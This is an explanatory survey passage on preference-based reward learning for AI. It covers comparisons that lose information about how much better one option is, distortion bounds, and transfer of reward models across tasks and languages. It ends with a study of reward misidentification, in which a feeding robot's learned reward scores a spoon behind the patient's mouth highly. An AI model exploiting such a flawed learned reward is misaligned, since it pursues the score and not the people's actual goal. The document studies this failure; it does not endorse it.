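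To train such a policy, two copies of the system can play against each other. Each produces a result, a person chooses the better one, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Wang and colleagues prove that this works with suitable reinforcement learning algorithms if people judge only the final situation, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end. So even without a reward function for the task, each copy still maximises a reward, namely its chance of winning a comparison.

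This is a sensible way to handle cycles, but we should first check where they come from. For the adviser who teaches in a different building each day, the equilibrium policy would pick each of the three meeting places a third of the time, regardless of the day. A reward model that received the day as part of the prompt could give the right place the highest score every time.

Winning comparisons can also be a poor goal when outcomes are uncertain. A policy that is slightly but noticeably better 60% of the time and disastrous the rest of the time could still win most comparisons.

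### Turning preference learning back into reward learning

If a single reward function does explain people's preferences, learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues prove this by placing a short procedure between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Choose one run as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, check every reward function that still fits the data. If they nearly agree on the gap between the new run and the reference, return that gap without asking anyone.
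3. Otherwise, ask people to compare the new run with the reference many times. Convert the win share into a gap, so that 75% becomes 1.1, and return it. Then discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

Measuring every run from the same reference solves the problem of the unknown constant, because the constant then changes every run's total by the same amount, however long the run is. The algorithm needs no more practice in its environment than it would with real rewards. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward function is and doesn't grow with the length of training.

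The proof requires the ordinary algorithm to tolerate small errors in its rewards and the true reward function to be among the candidates. It also assumes that the curve linking gaps to win shares is known, which is the same assumption that made the scale uncertain. The repeated answers in the third step must also be independent, which is unlikely if one person answers the same question a hundred times.

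The curve must also never become too flat. A gap of 5 predicts a win share of 99.3% and a gap of 6 predicts 99.8%, so telling them apart reliably takes well over a thousand comparisons. With the logistic curve, the number of questions guaranteed to be enough can grow exponentially with the length of a run, because longer runs allow larger gaps. Wang and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could reduce this number. Choosing a reference of similar quality to the runs being judged would also help, since detecting a small difference in score takes far fewer comparisons when win shares are near 50%.

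## What comparisons leave out: how much better one option is

A reward model has to learn how large each reward should be, but the annotators who compared the responses never stated how much better one was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two language models and three prompts. On a medical prompt, model A fixes a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, B has slightly better spelling and style. B wins two of the three comparisons, so counting wins selects B. But if fixing the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in spelling and style is worth 0.2, A leads 100 to 0.4.

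Knowing the better response to each prompt would be enough if one model could have all three improvements. But a model has limited capacity, and developers penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, so improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

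### Two developers, one dataset

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model if it learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In their proof, only two models are available, one that fixes a medical error and one that fixes a typo in a love letter. A developer who runs a health service prefers the first model, and one who runs a proofreading service prefers the second.

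Both developers prefer correct medical advice to incorrect advice, and the letter without the typo to the letter with it. Their comparisons are therefore identical, so an algorithm that learns from them will give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons can't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

Which model is best can depend on the scale of each prompt's scores. Multiplying the scores for the medical prompt by 500 doesn't change which response wins, but it can change which model is best. The unknown constant for each prompt, discussed in the previous section, doesn't have this effect because it adds the same amount to both models' totals.

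The theorem rules out an algorithm that is always right, but an algorithm could still be right most of the time. The theorem also doesn't depend on disagreement between people, since each developer has a single, consistent set of preferences.

### Two corrections that both win 99% of the time

The Bradley-Terry model turns win shares into score gaps, but these gaps don't measure how much better one response is, because a win share measures how reliably people notice and choose the better response. Suppose 99% of people choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one that has it, and 99% choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The odds are 99 to 1 in both cases, so both gaps are ln 99, or about 4.6, and the model treats the two corrections as equally valuable.

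The share of comparisons an option wins is a good guide to how much better it is only if people make more mistakes when the difference matters less. This is plausible for two clips of a robot running at slightly different speeds, but much less plausible when one pair of options differs in spelling and another in medical accuracy.

Most pairs get only one vote, so the reward model has to use similar pairs to infer how much better one option is (see the previous section). When developers collect several votes on a pair, many keep only the majority's choice, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

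*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models were bad at inferring how much better one option is. On two datasets with several annotators per pair, the models predicted similar score gaps for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs on which they largely agreed. Even models trained on every annotator's vote did this.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, so that each comparison also records the size of the difference. Money is a familiar scale on which $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

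The software divides each person's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that people who name large sums don't count for more. It then trains the model to make the gap between two scores match the payment, by minimising squared error. Large gaps dominate squared error, so the model concentrates on the most important improvements. The same property was a drawback when the 2017 researchers trained reward models on exact totals. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate payments for every prompt and pair of responses, training on payments in this way always finds the best available model.

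Five labellers provided more than 25,000 payment labels and reported that naming a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time for each comparison. One of the high values, 6.34, was for replacing the response "#NAME?", apparently a spreadsheet error, with a list of data structures. One of the low values, 0.13, was for choosing between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family".

To check whether the payments contained useful information, the researchers trained one model on payments and another on choices alone, then used both to predict held-out payments. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error. Some of this advantage may come from learning the units of the payments, which aren't in the choice data.

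A better test used pairs of imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then checked which model the software would select given only the payments or only the choices for single prompts. Payments led to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Payments gave the right answer in 44 of these and choices in 16. (Either answer counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.) With three prompts, then, ignoring how much better one option was caused a real but fairly uncommon problem.

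In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact score gaps in place of payments. Training on those gaps produced an average reward 50% higher than training on choices. It also reached a higher reward after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after 14,000. But these labels had no noise, unlike people's payments.

Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real labels:

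| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance, as judged by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

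Training on payments improved substance and worsened style, as intended. But both models favoured the preferred response only about half the time. The paper describes the last row as almost 55% more wins, which is about two more wins in every hundred.

The payments also have weaknesses. They were hypothetical, so labellers may have overstated them. Dividing by the spread corrects for a labeller who overstates every payment by the same factor, but not for one who overstates payments mainly for improvements that sound serious. Real money wouldn't guarantee consistent answers either, since the students who priced bets in Lichtenstein and Slovic's roulette experiment contradicted their own choices.

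Five labellers are also too few to represent a chatbot's users, and putting their answers on one scale assumes that they all care equally strongly overall. Even so, the method adds less than 10% to the labelling time, so it is worth testing on a larger group.

### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how much value can be lost by learning from comparisons alone. They assume that a language model gets a set of strategies from its initial training, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that further training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. Because the model can't distinguish all prompts, it has to use the same strategy, or the same random mix of strategies, for many of them.

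Choosing a strategy for a group of prompts is like holding an election in which the strategies are the candidates and the prompts are the voters. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer it.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a model can't distinguish between three prompts and has to choose one of three strategies for all of them. The values below fit their example:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Voting points |
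|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that, for each prompt, gives the best strategy two points, the second one point and the worst none. As Halpern and colleagues explain, fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking as the Borda count, given unlimited data and a separate score for every option. RLHF would therefore choose A, even though C has the highest total value. C is never the best strategy for any single prompt, but its value is always close to the best.

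A better algorithm couldn't reliably avoid this mistake. If C's values were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, every comparison would have the same result as before, but A would be the right choice, with a total of 2 against C's 0.5.

Voting theorists measure the loss by distortion, the value of the best available choice divided by the value of the actual choice. In the table, it is 2.7/2, or 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any algorithm, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided the possible prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the groups of prompts the model can distinguish.

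The proof uses an older construction from voting theory. Suppose there are 100 strategies and a model that can't distinguish between any of its prompts. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different best strategy. The algorithm can choose strategies at random, but it must give at least one of these ten strategies a probability of 10% or less.

Now suppose this neglected strategy is worth 1 to its own group, and every other strategy is worth 0 to that group. For the other nine groups, all strategies are worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the required rankings. Always using the neglected strategy gives an average value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm's average is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the distortion is about 6. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, it is about 51.

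We made this example unfavorable to the algorithm by choosing the values after seeing which strategy it neglected. The theorem limits what an algorithm can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much value a typical training run will lose.

Noise in people's choices can help show how much better one option is, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that annotators' mistakes are a reliable measure of value in reasoning tasks. They also show that a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an option's strength equals its value, still allows a large loss. Under that version, the better option wins 75% of the time whether the values are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03, so we can't tell from win shares which prompt has more at stake.

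### Why backtracking can lose

Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF has been less successful at teaching reasoning than training on automatically checked answers. Reasoning models often backtrack, rechecking a step or abandoning an approach. Backtracking wastes time when the model was on the right track, but it can lead to a correct answer when the model wasn't. A model can't always tell which situation it is in, so frequent backtracking may be the best overall strategy, like C in the table.

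Researchers found that most backtracking by DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, served no purpose on the problems they studied. But a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning coped much better than an ordinary one when they tampered with its working.

To test whether annotators would penalise backtracking, the researchers took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, only one of which backtracked. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, was used as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal.

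No human annotators took part in the test, which also left out problems where only backtracking gives the right answer. Preferring the more direct of two correct answers is reasonable, but it could still mislead training. Suppose direct answers are right 80% of the time and backtracking answers are always right. An annotator who prefers the direct answer when both are right will choose it for 80% of problems, even though backtracking solves more problems.

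One remedy is to tell annotators to record a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In this example, 80% of the pairs would then be ties and backtracking would win the rest. This rule works best when answers are either right or wrong. For an essay, many small improvements can matter, but annotators would record them all as ties.

Zhao and colleagues think adding a small number of scores to the comparisons is more promising. They cite an earlier theorem that keeping distortion within a fixed limit requires a number of scores proportional only to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 therefore quadruples the number of scores required.

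### When the voters are people

Disagreement between users can cause the same problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry curve. A number β measures how reliably choices follow values. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

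Suppose a quarter of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.14. The second group picks B only 67% of the time, but it is larger, so B wins 50.3% of all comparisons. A's average value is 0.25 and B's is 0.105, so choosing B gives a distortion (the ratio of these averages) of about 2.4.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

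(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. As β falls, choices become noisier and this limit approaches 1, because the noise reveals more about size. It also doesn't grow with the number of options, which is important because a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) takes another approach to this problem, with bounds that depend on the number of features describing the options.

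Gölz and colleagues show that training a policy to win comparisons against any other policy (the von Neumann winner discussed in the previous section) achieves the best possible guarantee. They find that standard RLHF can do much worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more favourable to RLHF. They analyse a version with clipped rewards and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

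Losses can be much smaller in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. When everyone received the same policy, trained to win comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28, meaning that the group got about 78% of the value of its own best fixed policy. When the policy could depend on a person's groups, the distortion was 1.08, or about 93% of that value. Choosing the wrong coffee also matters much less than giving the wrong medical advice.

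### Other ways to ask about size

Many annotators already give labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". These labels take little effort to collect but are not very consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat some comparisons after three days. When they had first called one response "slightly better", they preferred the same response again in only 17 of 29 cases, compared with 34 of 46 for the other comparisons.

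Finer scales can also take more effort. In experiments with robots, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reported that people found it slightly easier to make a choice with an "about equal" option than to show the strength of their preference on a scale.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried several measures of preference strength on a dataset with four annotations per pair. Their method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. With strength measured by agreement among annotators, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher on a standard test than one trained on choices alone, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match it. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and response times didn't help.

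Knowing how much better one option is than another can improve even a simple ranking. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C, even if nobody compared B with C.

Agreement between annotators, like a win share, doesn't measure how much better one option is. All four annotators may reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, while only three reject one with a dangerous medical error because the fourth misses it.

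Distinguishability queries raise a similar difficulty. In *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair's trajectories are easier to tell apart, and then picks the better trajectory in that pair only. This avoids the hardest comparisons and also gives information about how much better one trajectory is than the other.

The method suits robots whose movements differ in one obvious respect. In *DAPPER* (2025), people couldn't tell the two robot behaviours apart in about 60% of the most similar pairs, but they could in every pair once the difference was large enough. With chatbot answers, the difference that is easier to see may be the less important one, since a spelling mistake is often easier to spot than a wrong dose.

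Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

The two pairs can come from different prompts, so this question can supply the information that is missing according to Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. An annotator could say that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling. One such answer doesn't show whether the medical correction outweighs two spelling corrections, but comparing many differences can narrow down their sizes.

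During training, the score gap for the weaker preference becomes the target margin for the stronger one. If both gaps are 2, the loss on the stronger pair is 0.69 instead of the usual 0.13, so training keeps pushing that pair's scores apart. The method improved language models' answers, but the labels came from existing scores or from another language model, so we don't yet know how consistently people would answer these questions.

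Choices between gambles can also show how much better one option is, as described in an earlier section. But with Whitfill and Slocum's figures, a guaranteed improvement in spelling is worth as much as a 0.2% chance of fixing the medical error. Few annotators could say confidently whether the right figure was 0.2% or 2%.

Labellers could also compare whole models, since a person's preference between two models already includes all the trade-offs between prompts. This was practical when the models differed on three prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that choosing between two real chatbots could take a labeller weeks. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard doesn't solve the problem, because it combines votes on individual answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to these votes is effectively the same as using Borda scores.

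### Rubrics and automatic checkers

An automatic checker scores each answer on its own. In the earlier example, it would give backtracking 100 out of 100 and direct answers 80. Developers can reward brevity without letting it outweigh correctness. NVIDIA's length factor for questions about videos, described in the first section, never falls below 0.95, so backtracking would still score at least 95. But in a comparison between two correct answers, even a slight preference for brevity counts as a full win.

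A rubric can give an absolute score when no program can check the answer. A rubric for medical advice could give avoiding a dangerous error a weight of 50 and correct spelling a weight of 1. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose these weights, which set how much each criterion counts relative to the other. The judge also has to recognise the dangerous error, and no choice of weights can guarantee that.

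Neither method automatically determines how much one prompt should count relative to another. If every rubric has a maximum score of 1, a perfect refund letter gets the same score as perfect advice about a drug overdose. A checker that gives 1 for every solved problem likewise gives all problems equal weight. This may be fine for programming exercises, but a developer who cares more about medical advice has to give it a larger maximum reward or include more medical prompts in training.

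The training systems described in the first section combine these signals in different ways, and a rubric doesn't always produce an absolute score. For general chat, NVIDIA's judge uses a rubric to compare each response with a fixed answer, so the score is still relative to that answer.

Combining absolute scores with comparisons also requires a conversion between them, because they have no common unit. A reward of 1 from a checker means that an answer is correct, while a one-point gap between two responses in a Bradley-Terry model means that people prefer the higher-scoring one by odds of about 2.7 to 1. When one policy trains on both, the developer's choice of reward scaling and prompt mix determines how much a solved programming problem counts relative to a better conversation.

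## Whether preferences carry over to new tasks

The first section left one claim untested, which is that preferences are easier to extend to new tasks than rewards are. Suppose a developer has trained the table-clearing robot on 10,000 of its owner's comparisons and now wants it to fold laundry. Three different things might carry over:

- **The owner's preferences.** She dislikes broken plates and presumably dislikes torn shirts too. But nothing about tables settles whether she wants her socks rolled or flat.
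- **The labels.** These record which clip of a table she picked. To reuse them, software would have to work out which clips of folding correspond to which clips of clearing.
- **The fitted reward model.** This network outputs a number for any clip, including a clip of laundry, whether or not the number means anything there.

The owner's preferences can carry over to new tasks even when a reward model fitted to them doesn't. Most confusion about this claim comes from treating the preferences and the model as the same thing.

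### A robot meets lava

A preference over outcomes need not mention the environment, but a written reward function usually reflects the settings its author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only the target, dirt and grass. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain classifier, which was not trained on lava, produces a meaningless reading. The reward computed from that reading is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into the lava.

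Their remedy is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and only for the settings in which she tested it. Let w be the true value of each type of square, and let φ be the average number of squares of each type that the robot crosses when it follows Alice's written reward on the training map. The software's belief about w is then

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

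where P(w) is its belief beforehand, β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the value of lava is multiplied by zero in every term. If the software's earlier beliefs about lava didn't depend on the other terrains, it ends up exactly as uncertain about lava as it started.

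Suppose each dirt square scores −1 and Alice's reward function gives lava 0. A short route with two dirt squares and two lava squares scores −2, and a detour over nine dirt squares scores −9, so a robot that takes the function literally crosses the lava. But if lava could plausibly be worth anything from −10 to 10, the short route could score as low as −22, and a robot that judges routes by their worst plausible score takes the detour. In simulations, robots that inferred a range of plausible rewards and planned cautiously did much better than robots that took the reward literally. However, a cautious robot would also go a long way around a harmless patch of new paving.

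Comparisons could have saved the robot only if someone had thought to show Alice a clip with lava in it. She surely prefers that the robot not melt, and would say so if asked. But if she had compared 10,000 pairs of clips showing only grass and dirt, none of her labels would have concerned lava, and the fitted reward model's output for lava would have been as arbitrary as the written reward function's. Once she is shown a clip with lava, she has an advantage over the programmer, because she can reject the clip without deciding how many dirt squares a lava square is worth.

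### Rewards against policies

The argument so far seems to contradict a well-known claim by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour described the reward function as the most transferable definition of a task.

The conflict is much smaller than it appears. Ng and Russell compared a reward function with a policy and with a value function (a table of how good each situation is), not with a preference. A policy for driving to work is a list of turns, which is useless if one of the roads closes. A reward function such as "reach work, and lose 1 point per minute" still applies after the closure, so a planner can use it to find another route. Their 2000 claim is about the reward function that captures the task, while *Inverse Reward Design*, which Russell co-wrote, warns about the one somebody happened to write down.

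If a person's preferences meet the five axioms described earlier, some reward function ranks everything exactly as the person does in both the old environment and the new one, so it transfers as far as the preferences do. Preferences therefore have an advantage over a programmer's draft of the reward function, but not over a correct reward function, which is what people hope to recover when they train a reward model on comparisons.

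### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Comparisons can instead produce numbers that only make sense in the environment where people gave them. Under the regret model described earlier, people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if software fits a reward function to these judgments as if people were comparing summed rewards, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action.

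On the original task, the mistake does little harm. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still has the same best policies, and it learns faster because the immediate reward already indicates which action is best. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the standard method works so well despite describing people's preferences poorly.

Errors in the fitted values can make a loop of steps that should total 0 or less come out slightly positive, and the agent can then repeat that loop forever. Treating the fitted function as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. A simple rule based on the best loop's total and on whether the task should end predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those 75 runs.

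Knox and colleagues mention that reward functions generalise better when an environment's dynamics (what each action leads to) change. For example, suppose a van can reach its destination by a short road of three steps or a long road of four, and each step has a reward of −1. Taking the long road has an advantage of −1, and every step along the short road has an advantage of 0. A new barrier at the end of the short road then sends the van back to the junction.

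| Choice after the barrier goes up | True reward | Old advantages used as rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long road | −4 | −1 |
| Circle on the short road | −3 per lap, forever | 0 per lap, forever |

With the true reward, a planner switches to the long road. With the old advantages, it circles forever, because those numbers were calculated for a road that was open. (Potential-based shaping would have avoided this. It looks at where each step actually leads, so being sent back to the junction would have cost 3.)

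The same issue could affect chatbots. Developers commonly train them on one response at a time, which is the right way to use an advantage function because the best action is the one with the highest advantage. Adding up a reward model's scores over a long conversation is riskier, because the scores may be advantages rather than rewards.

### Moving the labels

A developer could reuse the labels from an old task. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) tried this with simulated robot arms. They started with only four labelled runs of an old task, such as pressing a button, and a collection of unlabelled runs of a new task, such as opening a window. Typically, two of the labelled runs came from a skilled policy and two from a random one.

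The software matches runs across tasks by comparing distances within each task. Suppose the original task has two skilled runs 1 unit apart and two random runs 4 apart, with the groups 10 apart. If the new task has two runs about 1 apart and two about 5 apart, with a wide gap between the pairs, the software matches the close pair to the skilled runs and labels each run in it as better than either of the others. The method depends on good and bad runs being spaced differently. If both pairs were equally tight, the distances alone couldn't show which pair was good.

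| Old task → new task | Transferred labels that were right | Success with transferred labels | Success with labels from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button → open window | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Press button → close door | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Press button → open drawer | 76.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Press button → sweep ball into hole | 69.5% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Fit nut on rod → move can | 70.0% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
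| Fit nut on rod → lift cube | 63.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

Across the ten pairs of tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, 74.9% of the transferred labels were right. Robots trained on those labels succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for labels from the true reward. The 78.1% was achieved with a reward model designed to tolerate wrong labels; with the ordinary reward model, the success rate with transferred labels was 71.2%.

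The achievement is smaller than it looks, however. For the four tasks at the top of the table, the unlabelled runs came from an agent that had already practised the new task using 2,000 to 8,000 labels for it. A developer facing a truly new task wouldn't have those runs. The method also requires both tasks to use the same set of actions, and it works less well as tasks become less alike. Liu and colleagues found that label accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with their measure of how different the tasks were.

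### Adapting a reward model

Hejna and Sadigh (*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, 2022) pre-trained a reward model on comparisons from ten robot tasks and adapted it to six new ones, rather than transferring the labels themselves. Pre-training searched for starting weights that would let the model predict a task's preferences well after one small adjustment on that task's comparisons. When new comparisons arrived, the software went back to the starting weights and adapted them again using everything collected so far.

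Adapting a pre-trained model to a new task took one-twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, an earlier method that started from scratch. With that smaller number of comparisons, the adapted models led to success rates near 100% on almost every task, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful. Continuing to train the pre-trained model in the ordinary way, without going back to the starting weights, gave results in between.

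A program with access to the true reward answered the comparisons in that test. Hejna and Sadigh also ran smaller tests in which people answered, and they could skip pairs that looked identical. With these human labels, PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window, and the pre-trained method did better. But pre-training seems to have hindered the robot at closing a door. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the reward model had learned from other tasks to favour reaching for the object first.

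The policies were then moved from simulation to a real robot arm. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

Whether this saves work depends on whether people have to provide the old labels. Liu and colleagues put the number of labels used in pre-training at 1.5 million. PEBBLE needed about 25,000 to learn to open a drawer, so a twentyfold reduction saves 23,750. If people had to give every label, the developer would need about 63 such tasks to save as many labels as pre-training used. Here, a program produced the old labels from reward functions that someone had already written. Hejna and Sadigh also expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

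### Other languages and harder problems

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a model's output in another, with no new labels. They did this for summaries in six languages, using labels that marked single summaries as good or bad, and for chat in three languages, using comparisons between pairs of responses.

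Both kinds of reward model carried over to other languages. For summaries, the system used a reward model trained in one language to pick the best of several candidates in another. Across the 30 pairings of different languages, a large language model acting as judge preferred the picked summary to an ordinary one 58.8% of the time. Translating the labels and training a new reward model on them did slightly worse, at 57.5%. Human judges agreed with the general result, and in the best case preferred the improved output more than 70% of the time.

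A reward model trained in another language sometimes even outperformed one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to give higher scores to particular words in its own language. A Spanish system can exploit this by using the words that a Spanish reward model scores highly, which a German system rarely writes. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

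These languages are fairly well resourced, and the standards for both tasks change little from one language to another. For example, a summary that leaves out the main point is bad in Turkish too. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer where good answers depend on culture.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer from easy maths problems to hard ones. Its reward models learned from labels that marked each step of a solution, or the final answer, as correct or incorrect. The labels covered only the easiest three of five difficulty levels, and the models then graded solutions at all five.

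The reward models were most useful for choosing among many attempts. With a reward model and 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the full test. Without a reward model, a majority vote among 256 attempts by a model of that size trained on easy problems solved at most 46.0%. The approach also worked for programming, where a reward model trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

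Using the reward model for reinforcement learning helped less, with the best run raising accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%. The published averages imply that the test had about 260 hard problems, so the gain was about three problems. Current language models solve such problems easily, but the experiment still shows that the ability to judge solutions can carry over to problems that nobody has labelled.

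### Fifteen million votes

The widest test of transfer used votes from internet forums. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took pairs of answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on votes from each of several sources, then tested it on judgments quite unlike forum votes. The figures below show how often it picked the right answer.

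| Source of votes | Chatbot users' choices | Questions with a known answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all subjects | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where a model trained only on votes about mathematics judged general chat, safety and code about as well as one trained on votes about every subject. Votes about mathematics can't account for this breadth, so most of it must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. The model may have learned from the votes mainly how to apply what it already knew, such as what an error looks like.

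Wang and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. Larger models also improved at picking the correct answer to questions that have one. But neither more data nor larger models helped on tests of subjective preference. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the people and AI systems that judged answers for those tests liked longer and richer ones.

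This result complicates the claim that preferences carry over to new tasks. The models' ability to recognise mistakes, which almost everyone dislikes, transferred well, but what they learned about taste, the part of a preference that differs between people, transferred badly.

Training on forum votes before training on human labels still improved results by more than 5% on many of the tests, and by more than 10% on some when only a few thousand labels were available.

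Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further and left preferences out of pre-training. They showed their model, POLAR, two responses from one language model and a third from another, and used the Bradley-Terry loss to train it to score the matching pair higher than a mismatched pair. They then trained it on people's rankings. In use, POLAR scores a response by how closely the response resembles a reference answer.

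The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR predicted preferences with 81.0% accuracy on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading earlier reward models, and with 85.5% accuracy on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. On average it beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 percentage points. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the earlier models' scores suggest that ordinary reward models can do very poorly on some kinds of task. But the reference answer probably accounts for some of POLAR's gain, because it is easier to judge answers with a good one to compare them to, and someone has to supply that answer for a new task.

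### Accurate on the test, wrong on the robot

The most worrying failures occur even when the task stays the same. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. The reward models predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but most of the robots trained on them failed. Human inconsistency can't be to blame, because a program generated the comparisons from the true reward.

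| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot shows what went wrong. The true reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned to score the signed difference instead of the distance. Here is a simplified version, with positions in centimetres and other terms left out:

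| Position of the spoon | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 in front | −5 | −5 |
| 20 behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

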